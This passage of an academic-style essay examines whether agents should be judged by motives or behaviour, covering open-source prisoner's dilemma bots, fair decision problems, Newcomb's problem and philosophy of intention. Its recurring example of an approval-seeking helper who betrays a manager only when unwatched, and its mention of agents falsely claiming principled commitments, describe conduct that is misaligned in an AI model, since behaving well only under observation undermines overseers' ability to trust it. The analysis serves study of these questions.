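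Edelman and colleagues argue that the other side can learn from an agent's values which outcomes the agent cares about and which norms it will follow in a wide range of circumstances. Values can therefore cover situations that nobody thought to put in a contract, and each side can look for agreements that serve the other's values as well as its own. A single motive had the same advantage over separate habits in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations. Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from other influences on choice. In one approach they favour, a value is a criterion that people use for more than instrumental reasons, which would rule out an approval seeker's interest in looking helpful.

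This generality makes the commitments less precise. Kalai and colleagues' devices work because each fixes an action against every opposing device, whereas a promise to be fair may fit several actions. Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about principles written in ordinary language. An AI system instructed to be helpful might respond to a student's request for the answers to a take-home exam by supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues want values in a more structured form that records how they relate to one another and what justifies them, but leave open how to formalise such commitments to guarantee cooperation.

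They also suggest that agents judge a proposed agreement by whether they could justify it to everyone involved. This might help with the race over contracts, because Row would find it hard to justify winning nine times in ten. But it would restrain only an agent that really valued being able to justify its agreements. Edelman and colleagues list stopping agents from falsely claiming principled commitments as an open problem, and in Gauthier's formula every successful false claim adds to *q*.

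## The objection that a fair test looks only at what an agent does

When players reward each other for visible motives, an agent can lose out without having chosen badly. JustBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues describe, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot applies the same test, so the two programs act the same way against any opponent. Suppose each meets an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. Both can prove that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so both cooperate. FairBot gets 2, but JustBot gets −1 because the opponent defects against it.

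JustBot's loss is no evidence that it chooses worse than FairBot, since the two make the same choice here and everywhere else. On the fourth view, a fair test of decision-making gives agents the same payoff whenever they act the same way. People make a related moral complaint when others judge them for their thoughts, but the complaint in decision theory concerns only whether a low payoff shows that an agent decided badly.

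### What makes a problem fair

The reference article *Fair problem class* defines a fair problem as one in which payoffs depend on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. An offer of $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. Paying the $10 only to agents that choose X because it comes first alphabetically would be unfair, since an agent that chose X for the money would get nothing.

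Fair problems are also known as extensional problems, and provability logic gives the idea an exact form. Take a problem with two actions and two outcomes. Let *a* be the statement that one agent takes the first action, and *b* the same statement about another agent. Let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be the statements that these agents get the better outcome. The problem is fair if

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*)).

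The condition is that two agents that act alike get the same outcome. This always holds when the outcome depends only on what the agent does when it is run. It can fail when the outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent.

Suppose an agent gets a prize if Peano arithmetic proves that it takes the first action. One agent always takes that action, and another takes it if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, both agents take the action. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the second agent does, so only the first gets the prize.

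FairBot cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate, not with every opponent that cooperates. A match against FairBot is therefore unfair by the strict formula, but it meets a looser standard, which requires the same outcome only for agents that *provably* act alike.

### Newcomb's problem as a fair test

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares use fairness to compare theories of rational choice. One of their main tests is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor offers an agent two boxes, and the agent can take both or only box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only B, and otherwise nothing. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already either filled box B or left it empty when the agent chooses.

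- Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent that takes only B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The theory recommends taking only B.
- Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The agent can no longer affect what is in B, and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking B alone. The theory recommends taking both.
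- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, considers what would happen if the agent's decision procedure had a different output. The prediction depends on that procedure too, so the theory recommends taking only B.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that anyone can design a problem to punish a particular theory. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow evidential decision theory, but the payout would be no evidence of how well that theory makes decisions. They therefore compare theories only on problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They argue that Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds to the choice it expects and not to the reasoning behind it. They knew of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival.

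### No agent is best against every opponent

Without some restriction, no agent could pass. For any agent X, there could be an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, while any other agent can get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues point out that X therefore cannot be the best agent against every opponent, however well it reasons.

This opponent identifies X by its text, but an opponent that looks only at conduct can be just as troublesome. For example, Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot cooperates with an agent if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot.

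| | Action against DefectBot | TrollBot's action | Payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | 0 |
| FairBot | defects | defects | 0 |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | 0 |

FairBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, and it defects against FairBot. FairBot finds no proof that TrollBot cooperates with it, so it defects too. The same happens with PrudentBot. An agent can do well against TrollBot only by letting DefectBot exploit it. The highest payoff, 3, would go to a program that defects against TrollBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program.

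TrollBot is a modal agent, so it treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. If payoffs may depend on an agent's whole policy, as in *Fair problem class*, TrollBot is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes TrollBot, because an agent's payoff against it depends on how that agent would behave in a different match. But PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, so their definition excludes matches against PrudentBot too.

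TrollBot is one case of a general result. If two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal opponent, some other modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Roughly, it checks how each agent treats the opponent on which they differ, as TrollBot does with DefectBot. Such an agent can favour either of the two, so each does better than the other against some opponent.

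An agent can also fail to reach mutual cooperation without anyone punishing it. Barasz and colleagues define a series of programs called WaitFairBot, in which proving that each program cooperates takes stronger axioms than it did for the one before. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with every program past some point in the series.

Barasz and colleagues did not expect anyone to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot. They thought PrudentBot was probably good enough for the opponents one might expect to find, but they had no formal standard to support this.

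### Fair problems that defeat a given theory

Limiting the tests to fair problems does not produce a best theory either. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct, for any decision theory XDT, a problem in which XDT does worse than a rival. An agent must take exactly one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all of this.

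- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000. The opaque box then contains $2,000, and an agent with a different theory can take it.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty and XDT's followers get nothing. Other agents can get $1,000 from the transparent box.
- If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is again empty. An agent that always takes the transparent box gets $1,000, while a follower of XDT may end up with nothing.

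The problem meets the strict definition of fairness. Everyone finds the same boxes with the same contents, and any two agents who take the same box get the same amount. The person who fills the boxes has to work out what XDT recommends, but doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows. Adding an exception to XDT for this one problem would only create a new theory, and the same method would produce a new problem on which that theory fails.

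Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten boxes, and $1,000,000 goes into the one that XDT's followers are least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. XDT's followers have at most a 10% chance of getting the money, which they reach by choosing each box with equal probability. But then the money is in box 1, and anyone else who works this out can take it.

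The argument also works in provability logic. Suppose a problem gives the best outcome to agents whose action differs from *t*, the action that a theory T takes in that problem, and the second-best outcome to the rest. This definition is circular, because *t* and the problem depend on each other. But if T's choices depend only on what is provable, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that *t* has exactly one value. The outcome then depends only on whether an agent's action equals this value, so the problem is fair by the formula above. T always gets the second-best outcome, and a program that takes another action gets the best.

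One could reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be the same. They are physically equivalent if the same actions have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents have the same beliefs. Followers of XDT and of a rival theory face the two boxes in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about how the boxes' contents relate to their own choice. If a fair comparison requires the same beliefs, this case does not show that XDT does worse than the rival theory.

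This reply would also disqualify many comparisons based on Newcomb's problem. People who know which decision theory they follow can predict their choice and infer what is probably in box B. A causal and an evidential decision theorist would therefore have different beliefs about its contents before choosing.

Skalse also considers whether XDT might be right to recommend the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000 if it does, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. However, the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse doubts that this differs much from saying that the two agents face different problems.

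Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows functional decision theory. Fiona always loses this game, though others might win. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in a game that punishes acting like Carl. But they had no general method for finding the matching game, so the notion of fairness they need remains an intuition.

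A weaker result in favour of fair problems concerns an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. This agent does as well as possible on any provably fair problem in provability logic if it has enough true axioms about the consistency of arithmetic. However, the axioms have to suit the problem, and the strengthened agent will still fail on some other problem.

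The result covers problems that run the agent, but not all problems that depend on proofs about it. For example, suppose an agent faces two problems. In the first, it gets a prize if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes left, and in the second, it gets a prize if Peano arithmetic proves that it goes right. A program that always goes left gets the first prize, and one that always goes right gets the second. But no agent that bases its choice only on what is provable can get both.

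1. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement. The agent would then have the same information in both problems and would go the same way. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
2. To get both prizes, the agent must provably go left in one problem and provably go right in the other. Peano arithmetic would then prove that it goes different ways.
3. Combining these steps would give a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

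Both problems reward agents only for what they provably do, which is also what FairBot responds to. Even an opponent that ignores motives can therefore belong to a set of opponents that no such agent handles perfectly.

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

Everyone agrees that people who take only box B usually leave richer, but followers of causal decision theory deny that this shows better judgement. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had the chance to get a million, because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already made the same point, that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality.

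Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor punishes people for taking two boxes, not for being rational. It would reward an agent that took only B for any reason, even a foolish one, as long as the agent's choice was predictable.

The two sides use different standards of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem fair if the predictor responds only to the agent's choice. Causal decision theorists consider it fair if all agents have the same options when they choose. Newcomb's problem is unfair by the second standard because one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one. In Skalse's example with two boxes, every agent has exactly the same options, so causal decision theorists have no grounds to call it unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, regard the closely related game about Fiona's copy as unfair to Fiona.

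The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published some of his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand. If the behaviour only has to be evidence of the outcome, evidential decision theory will often do better than functional decision theory. If the agent's action has to change the outcome, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the result also depends on what is in box B. Schwarz sees a reading on which functional decision theory does best in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to the theory.

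Schwarz also questions how to measure success. Suppose someone can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a ruinous secret from getting out. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such demands. But this person has already received one, and paying is far better than ruin. Functional decision theorists do better only if the comparison includes the demands they never receive. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count demands that never arrive. But the engineer would also have to count the chance that someone punishes followers of functional decision theory, which is the kind of problem the fairness condition was meant to exclude.

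An engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay the blackmailer, and causal decision theory will recommend that refusal. Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

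In a later post, Schwarz applied the causal standard directly, arguing that causal decision theorists always end up $1,000 ahead when given the same choices. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells, 2019) likewise distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Wells describes a new case and argues that in it, followers of evidential decision theory have the same opportunities as followers of causal decision theory but end up poorer. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells's example could describe any of four different problems, and that followers of evidential decision theory do at least as well in every one. So people who agree that opportunities should be equal can still disagree about whether they are equal in a particular case.

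A commenter on the post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggested that causal decision theory is about which action is best in an agent's present situation, while functional decision theory is about which procedure is best to have across all situations. This seems right but incomplete. A two-boxer can regret having been predictable without regretting taking both boxes, and an inspector who reads an agent's program before playing against it responds to the procedure.

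### Opponents that do judge by internals

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues from symmetry that unfair problems can be left out. If one being gives $1,000,000 to followers of causal decision theory, we can imagine another that gives the same amount to followers of functional decision theory. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and only fair problems affect the comparison.

The argument assumes that they are equally likely, but real populations may not be balanced this way. In Howard's mixed population, five players rewarded one particular text, and nobody rewarded the others. A player entering that population would be foolish to submit a different program just because the other players were biased. Someone deciding which agent to build needs to know which opponents it will meet, and dismissing the awkward ones as unfair may just excuse the agent's failures.

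The complaint also depends on who counts as the agent. In an open-source game, each player chooses a program to submit, and any two players who submit the same program against the same opponent get the same payoff. The game is therefore fair to the players. It may be unfair to JustBot, but the player who submitted JustBot could have submitted FairBot.

The post *LDT and everything else can be irrational* uses the objection against its own supporters. LDT is logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. In the post's game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing.

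Suppose a follower of logical decision theory plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's number will not change, so the follower names $1 and the rock "gets" $9. Two followers who play each other can average at most $5 each, because the game is symmetrical, so a rock does better against a follower than another follower does. But nobody can benefit from this by becoming like the rock, because the follower refuses to give in to a person who decides to name $9 whatever happens, or who builds a robot to do so.

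The post extends the argument to any agent X. If X always names $1 against the rock, the rock gets $9 from X, while a copy of X gets at most $5 on average. If X doesn't always name $1, it does worse against the rock than an agent that does. Either way, something outperforms X against some opponent.

Commenters objected that this game is unfair because the follower's response depends on the other player's algorithm, not just the number that player names. The poster replied that if a match against a follower of logical decision theory is unfair, then the follower doesn't belong in a class of fair agents. The reply has some force, since the follower treats the rock and the robot differently even though they name the same number in every game. It is hard to object to payoffs that depend on a player's internals while defending an agent that sets other players' payoffs that way.

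The follower has a reason to treat the robot differently from a rock. Giving in to the robot rewards the person who built it, while giving in to a rock doesn't encourage anyone to make more rocks. The follower doesn't have to refuse the robot every time. If it names $1 with a probability of 0.55 and otherwise asks for more, the robot averages $4.95, slightly less than an equal split would bring, so building the robot doesn't pay.

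### When a feature is relevant

A middle position is that a judge may consider a feature of an agent only if it bears on how the agent will treat the judge. The judge could then consider motives, which can predict betrayal, but not spelling or spacing.

BlueEyedBot follows FairBot's rule with blue-eyed agents and defects against everyone else. A comment line in a program's code can represent its eye colour. If two FairBots differ only in eye colour, the blue-eyed one gets 2 against BlueEyedBot and the brown-eyed one gets 0, which looks like plain prejudice.

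Yet BlueEyedBot passes the test as stated. The brown-eyed FairBot defects against it, so eye colour perfectly predicts how the two FairBots will treat it. But this is only because BlueEyedBot acts on eye colour. The test should therefore depend on how the agent would treat the judge if the judge ignored the feature. Both FairBots would cooperate with BlueEyedBot if it ignored eye colour, so eye colour is irrelevant and BlueEyedBot fails.

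MetaBlueEyedBot ignores eye colour. It follows FairBot's rule with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot and defects against all others. The brown-eyed FairBot gets 0 again, this time because of how it treats BlueEyedBot. BlueEyedBot's prejudice has made the two FairBots act differently, so they are no longer behaviourally equivalent. A rule that lets judges consider any conduct would therefore allow MetaBlueEyedBot to treat them differently too. The revised test does not allow this, because the brown-eyed FairBot would cooperate with MetaBlueEyedBot if MetaBlueEyedBot ignored how that FairBot treats BlueEyedBot.

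PrudentBot passes because an agent's treatment of DefectBot is good evidence of whether PrudentBot would gain by defecting against that agent. TrollBot relies on the same relevant feature but acts against its own interests. It gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3, and 0 against FairBot when mutual cooperation would give it 2. The test must therefore also require that the judge's response make sense given what the feature predicts.

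One way to make the middle position precise is to define fair players in layers. A player is fair if its choices depend only on what it expects players to do in fair games. Any further players it considers must be fair and simpler than itself. DefectBot is fair because it ignores its opponent, so PrudentBot may refer to it. BlueEyedBot is unfair, so MetaBlueEyedBot may not refer to it. The weakness of this definition is that a player's expectations can be prejudiced. A judge convinced that brown-eyed agents always defect will defect against them first, and when brown-eyed FairBots defect in return, the judge will find its belief confirmed.

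The middle position has more trouble with the rock and the robot. Both treat the judge identically, so the revised test gives the judge no grounds for giving in to one and not the other. The difference is in how other people will treat the judge once they learn that robots work. Widening the test to include this would make it legitimate to refuse the robot. But it would also give BlueEyedBot a defense if other blue-eyed agents would punish it for cooperating with a brown-eyed one.

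## The objection that people should answer for acts, not motives

When a program scores badly because of its eye colour, decision theorists ask only whether the score measures anything. A person in a similar position may also have a moral complaint. It seems unjust to hold people's private reasons against them if they do everything that others could fairly ask.

### The doctor who dislikes her patient

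The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a patient who is dying in great pain. Only one drug will relieve the pain, but it will also kill him, and he wants to take it. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. Thomson thinks the doctor has a serious moral fault but may still give the drug. Otherwise the patient would have to go on suffering until a doctor with better intentions came on duty.

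T. M. Scanlon defends this conclusion in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy. He uses "intention" to mean what the agent took to count in favour of the act, which is close to a motive. He holds that an act is impermissible when there are decisive reasons against it, and that the agent's intention is not usually one of them. If someone breaks a promise in order to make money, we can criticise their greed, but the act is wrong because they promised.

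The doctrine of double effect opposes this view. It holds that people may sometimes cause a death as a side effect of doing good, but may not aim at one, even as a means to something good. Two of Scanlon's cases seem to support it:

- A hospital has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one patient whose disease is more advanced. The doctors may save the five.
- A hospital has enough of a drug to save one patient. Five others need organs, and would get them if this patient died. The doctors may not withhold the drug.

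In both hospitals, the doctors could save five patients by withholding the drug from one, but only the doctors who want the organs would intend that patient's death.

Scanlon explains the difference without mentioning anyone's aims. Doctors have a duty to treat their patients. Other patients' need for the same drug justifies an exception to that duty, but their need for a patient's organs does not, because people have a special claim to their own bodies. This is true whatever a doctor intends. Doctors who withhold the drug to get the organs are reasoning badly, and Scanlon thinks it is easy to mistake this flaw for what makes the act wrong.

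Thomson also argues that the doctrine leads to strange advice. If a pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital, it would be odd to tell him to examine his own intentions. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that people who are still deciding what they may do usually have no settled intention to examine. But a pilot who already plans to use the explosion to kill the children and terrorise the enemy can sensibly ask whether he may act for that reason, and the answer is no.

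The dispute makes less difference to what bystanders should do than one might expect. In another of Thomson's cases, Alfred buys what he thinks is poison to kill his sick wife, but it is the only cure. Thomson thinks he may give it to her. McMahan thinks it would be impermissible for him to give it to her in order to kill her. Yet if the medicine were so expensive that nobody could demand it of him, McMahan would encourage him to give it to her.

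### Motives that nobody chose

Scanlon also argues that questions of permissibility apply only to options people can choose between, and people cannot choose what to see as a reason. In his example, a politician hates a man but rescues him because his death would leave her opponent a large inheritance to spend on the campaign. It would be pointless to tell her to rescue him out of concern for his life if his life means nothing to her. The only useful question is whether she may rescue him, and she obviously may.

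McMahan agrees about the rescue but thinks it proves little, because wanting to limit an opponent's funds isn't wrong. A reason can be acceptable without being admirable, as when someone refrains from stealing only to stay out of prison.

McMahan also thinks the argument excuses too much. Suppose someone could save a stranger easily and safely, but doesn't care about the stranger and would gain nothing. The stranger's need is the only reason to help, and this person doesn't see it as one. If people have duties only where they can choose their reasons, this person has no duty to help. McMahan would instead condemn such people for not thinking hard enough to see the reason. That seems fair when they are capable of seeing it, but less so when they are not.

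### Punishing thoughts

Roman law already had a rule against punishing anyone merely for thinking. Mendlow (2018), in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?*, notes that lawyers almost never question this rule but have trouble justifying it. It covers beliefs, desires, fantasies and unexecuted intentions. Once someone has acted, courts can still consider their mental state. Criminal courts punish intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness, and recklessness more than negligence (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026, *Mental states*).

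The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended the rule partly on grounds of privacy, since the authorities would have to intrude a great deal to find out who had guilty intentions. Mendlow replies that life would also be intolerable if the state punished every unkind act, but this is a reason to punish only serious ones, and the state could be equally selective about thoughts. Some thoughts are dangerous, too. If a capable person with the means to kill has firmly decided to do so, the risk may be as great as that from reckless driving. Mendlow offers a different argument:

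1. The state may punish a type of offence only if it could, in principle, use direct force to stop people from committing it.
2. Using force to change someone's thoughts, for instance with a mind-altering drug, violates their right to mental integrity.
3. The state therefore may not punish thoughts, because doing so would be an indirect form of mind control.

*Think Again* (Wallace-Wolf, 2021) bases the rule on the value of thinking. People have a moral interest in being able to think, and part of thinking is believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when it is not.

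These arguments protect someone who has only had a bad thought better than someone who has acted and whose motive others want to consider. Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, goes further and argues that courts should punish offenders only for the criminal act, never for the mental state as a separate wrong. This would change how courts punish attempts, hate crimes and terrorism.

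### The honest shopkeeper

The best-known case on the other side is Immanuel Kant's example, included in *Primary texts for Kantian ethics*, of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. Duty requires this, but the shopkeeper may be doing it only to keep customers. Velleman contrasts him with a shopkeeper who would like to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, of the two, only the reluctant shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

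Part of Kant's case concerns reliability. He argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that when people do the right thing from a motive unconnected with morality, the match between their act and morality is "only contingent and precarious", because the same motive will more often lead them to do wrong. This is the argument from prediction again, and its strength depends on the circumstances. A shopkeeper who is honest out of self-interest might stay honest for a lifetime if he has many competitors and observant customers.

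Kant also held that a good will keeps its full value even if it achieves nothing, and no fact about competitors could count against that view. But he did not think the profit-seeking shopkeeper did wrong by charging fair prices, so he and Thomson need not disagree about the act.

P. F. Strawson started from how people feel when others hurt or help them. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of malice, but you won't resent it in the same way. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* discusses Strawson's claim that resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of other people's will towards us, and quotes Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell a stumble from a kick. Strawson contrasted these responses with a detached attitude that treats people as things to manage or cure, which would be the only attitude left to someone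 who never cared why others acted.

Strawson's argument is a strong reason to care about motives even when they predict nothing. However, he was describing responses to the will that people show in their behaviour, so his argument does not justify searching for hidden malice in someone who has behaved well.

### Permissibility and meaning

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing an act's permissibility from its meaning. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that an act's meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. In one of Scanlon's examples, a Mafioso pays for his dinner because he feels like showing off. He owes the money, so paying is permissible. But he gives no thought to what his host is entitled to, and the host can reasonably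 mind that.

On this view, Thomson is right that the doctor may give the drug, and Strawson is right that the patient would have something to resent. Motives can also indirectly affect whether an act is permissible, because they help predict what someone will do next and it can be wrong to mislead people about them. Scanlon imagines telling a close friend about his plans to run for office while the friend secretly intends to run for the same post. The friend should stop the conversation, since Scanlon is speaking freely only because he assumes they are not rivals. For the same reason, an approval seeker may act wrongly by letting a manager confide in them on the mistaken assumption that they share the manager's goal, even if they complete every task.

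Lillehammer doubts that an act's permissibility can always be separated so neatly from its meaning. Suppose someone tells your friends, truthfully and only to humiliate you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition. The intention seems to be part of what the act is and enough to explain why it is wrong. The attempt to humiliate you would seem wrong even if you were so used to this person's bullying that you no longer cared, so harm to you does not seem to explain the wrong.

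The example is convincing, and Scanlon's earlier paper had left open the possibility of such cases. But it does not extend easily to the approval seeker or the shopkeeper, since a fair price is fair whatever the reason for charging it.

### How people judge motives

Most people do hold selfish motives against someone who has done good. In a study by George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014), participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. The workplace was a homeless shelter in one version and a coffee shop in the other. Participants judged him more harshly for volunteering at the shelter, although his work there helped people in need.

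People seem less severe when they have to decide how to treat someone. In Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's experiment, described earlier, many participants still rewarded kindness that might have been self-interested. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Newman and Cain's participants knew the man's motive and Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich's had to guess. But people may still be willing to repay someone whose motive has damaged their moral reputation.

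The weight people give to mental states also depends on what they are judging. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments by Fiery Cushman (2008) on how an agent's desires, the agent's beliefs and the occurrence of harm affect moral judgement. Participants judged wrongness mainly by the agent's desires and beliefs, whether or not any harm occurred, but their judgements of blame and punishment depended much more on the outcome. Character judgements, which serve to predict behaviour, rely heavily on mental states.

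Mental states matter less in some places than in others. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared moral judgements in ten societies and found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that when kinship largely determines whom people deal with, they gain less from working out who would make a good partner. But judgements varied between scenarios in all ten societies, so none of them simply ignored mental states. Mental states also count for little in some areas of Western law, such as contract law, where a party who breaks a contract is generally liable whether or not they meant to.

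Other findings support the complaint that judging motives is unfair. Mark Alicke (1992) asked people about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home. Participants attributed worse mental states to the driver, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, even though his driving and the accident were the same. In another study, strong partisans in the United States gave political opponents less credit for an innocent explanation than they gave their own side. Someone who considers motives may therefore misjudge the act as well.

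### Blame, punishment and refusing to rely

Suppose the manager from the earlier example discovers that a helper works only for approval. The manager could blame the helper, cut their pay, or give the next unsupervised task to someone else. The objection is stronger against some of these responses than others.

The objection is strongest against the pay cut, which is a punishment. The helper has done the work and earned the money, so taking some of it away would penalise the helper for a state of mind. Even if the helper had done something wrong, Mendlow's argument would allow punishment only for the act.

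Blame is harder to rule out. As Lillehammer explains, Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to conclude that their attitudes have damaged a relationship and to change one's own attitudes in response. For example, a friendship might become an arrangement of mutual convenience. Blame in this sense doesn't have to involve a sanction, and it can be appropriate even if the other person could not have acted differently. So people can't escape it just because they don't choose their motives. A better defence for the helper is that wanting approval may not have damaged the relationship.

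Refusing to rely on someone does not require criticising them. A person might leave their house keys with one neighbour rather than a kinder one who keeps losing things. The kinder neighbour did not choose to be forgetful, but that is no reason to give them the keys. In Mendlow's account, even the state may question someone who intends to commit a crime, follow them and stand ready to stop them, although it may not punish them for the intention. If the state may take these precautions because of an intention, a manager may surely assign a task to someone else.

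Someone with a good motive may still be the wrong person to rely on. McMahan describes a commander who has a justified mission to destroy a military site beside a hospital. One pilot would fly it for the right reason but would probably miss or get shot down. The other would almost certainly hit the site, but wants to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly, yet the commander may send him because he will carry out the mission. The commander can accept the bad motive because it won't change what the pilot does on this flight.

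The same reasoning limits what the manager may do. An approval seeker does as well as anyone on a task that others watch, so concern about reliability is no reason to refuse them that task. If the manager refuses anyway, the refusal is an expression of blame or a disguised punishment.

Refusal can also become a punishment when it is meant to change someone. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish choosing good partners from controlling existing partners by imposing costs on them. One test is whether the manager would still want another helper if the refusal could not affect this one's future behaviour. The consequences of refusal matter too. If every employer turned the helper away, the result might be worse than a fine. And some things, such as emergency medical care, are owed to people whatever their motives.

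The complaint about privacy applies to how the manager found out. A manager who read the helper's letters did something wrong, even if the letters contained a good reason to choose someone else. The complaint is weak in an open-source game, where players know that others can read their programs.

### When approval is well aimed

*Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, in the London Review of Books, describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but he would have no reason to spare the man if there were no publicity to gain. The problem is less that he wants approval than that he cares about nothing else. By McMahan's standard, wanting approval is usually an acceptable reason to help, even if it isn't an admirable one. Kant thought that when a love of honour happens to lead people to do something useful and right, it deserves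 praise and encouragement, though not esteem.

How much others can rely on someone who seeks approval depends on what wins it. If patients approve of doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds, a doctor who wants approval will prescribe them, even though they do no good. If patients approve only of treatment that works, and can tell whether it worked, the same motive will lead the doctor to treat them well.

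Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a helper would gain 3 by betraying the manager and lose approval worth 10 if the manager found out. The helper will stay loyal as long as the chance of discovery is above 30%. If the manager can discover 40% of betrayals after the fact, the helper will be loyal even when nobody is watching, and trusting this helper will yield 2 per task, as much as trusting someone who shares the manager's goal. But if the helper would gain 12 from a betrayal, the helper would betray the manager even if discovery were certain.

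## Whether motives add anything once behaviour is known

People who think provable behaviour is enough and people who want to know motives usually differ in what they assume an inspector already knows. If an inspector knows an agent's whole policy, learning its motive will not help in the game at hand. It is less clear how often an inspector knows that much.

### The argument from complete knowledge

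1. Each player's payoff depends only on the actions that the players take.
2. An agent's policy determines what it does in every case or, if it randomises, how likely it is to take each action.
3. The inspector knows the agent's policy and knows which case has come up.
4. The inspector therefore knows what the agent will do now, or the exact odds, and can work out the best response.
5. Learning the agent's motive would not change those odds, so it would not change the best response either.

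A manager who knows the approval-seeking helper's policy, and knows that nobody will be watching today, expects a betrayal. The helper's desire for approval explains the betrayal, but knowing about it doesn't change the manager's prediction.

The table shows what the manager can earn with different information in the earlier example, where half the helpers share the goal and someone watches half the tasks.

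| What the manager knows | Average payoff per task |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this helper or this task | 0 |
| The helper's motive | 1 |
| Whether anyone will be watching | 1 |
| The helper's motive and whether anyone will be watching | 1.5 |
| The helper's policy and whether anyone will be watching | 1.5 |
| All three | 1.5 |

Trusting goal-sharers on every task and approval seekers only on watched ones yields ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ × 2 = 1.5. Learning the motive is therefore worth 0.5 to a manager who already knows whether anyone will be watching, and nothing to one who also knows the helper's policy.

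Step 1 excludes players who care about motives for their own sake, like those in Rabin's model of fairness.

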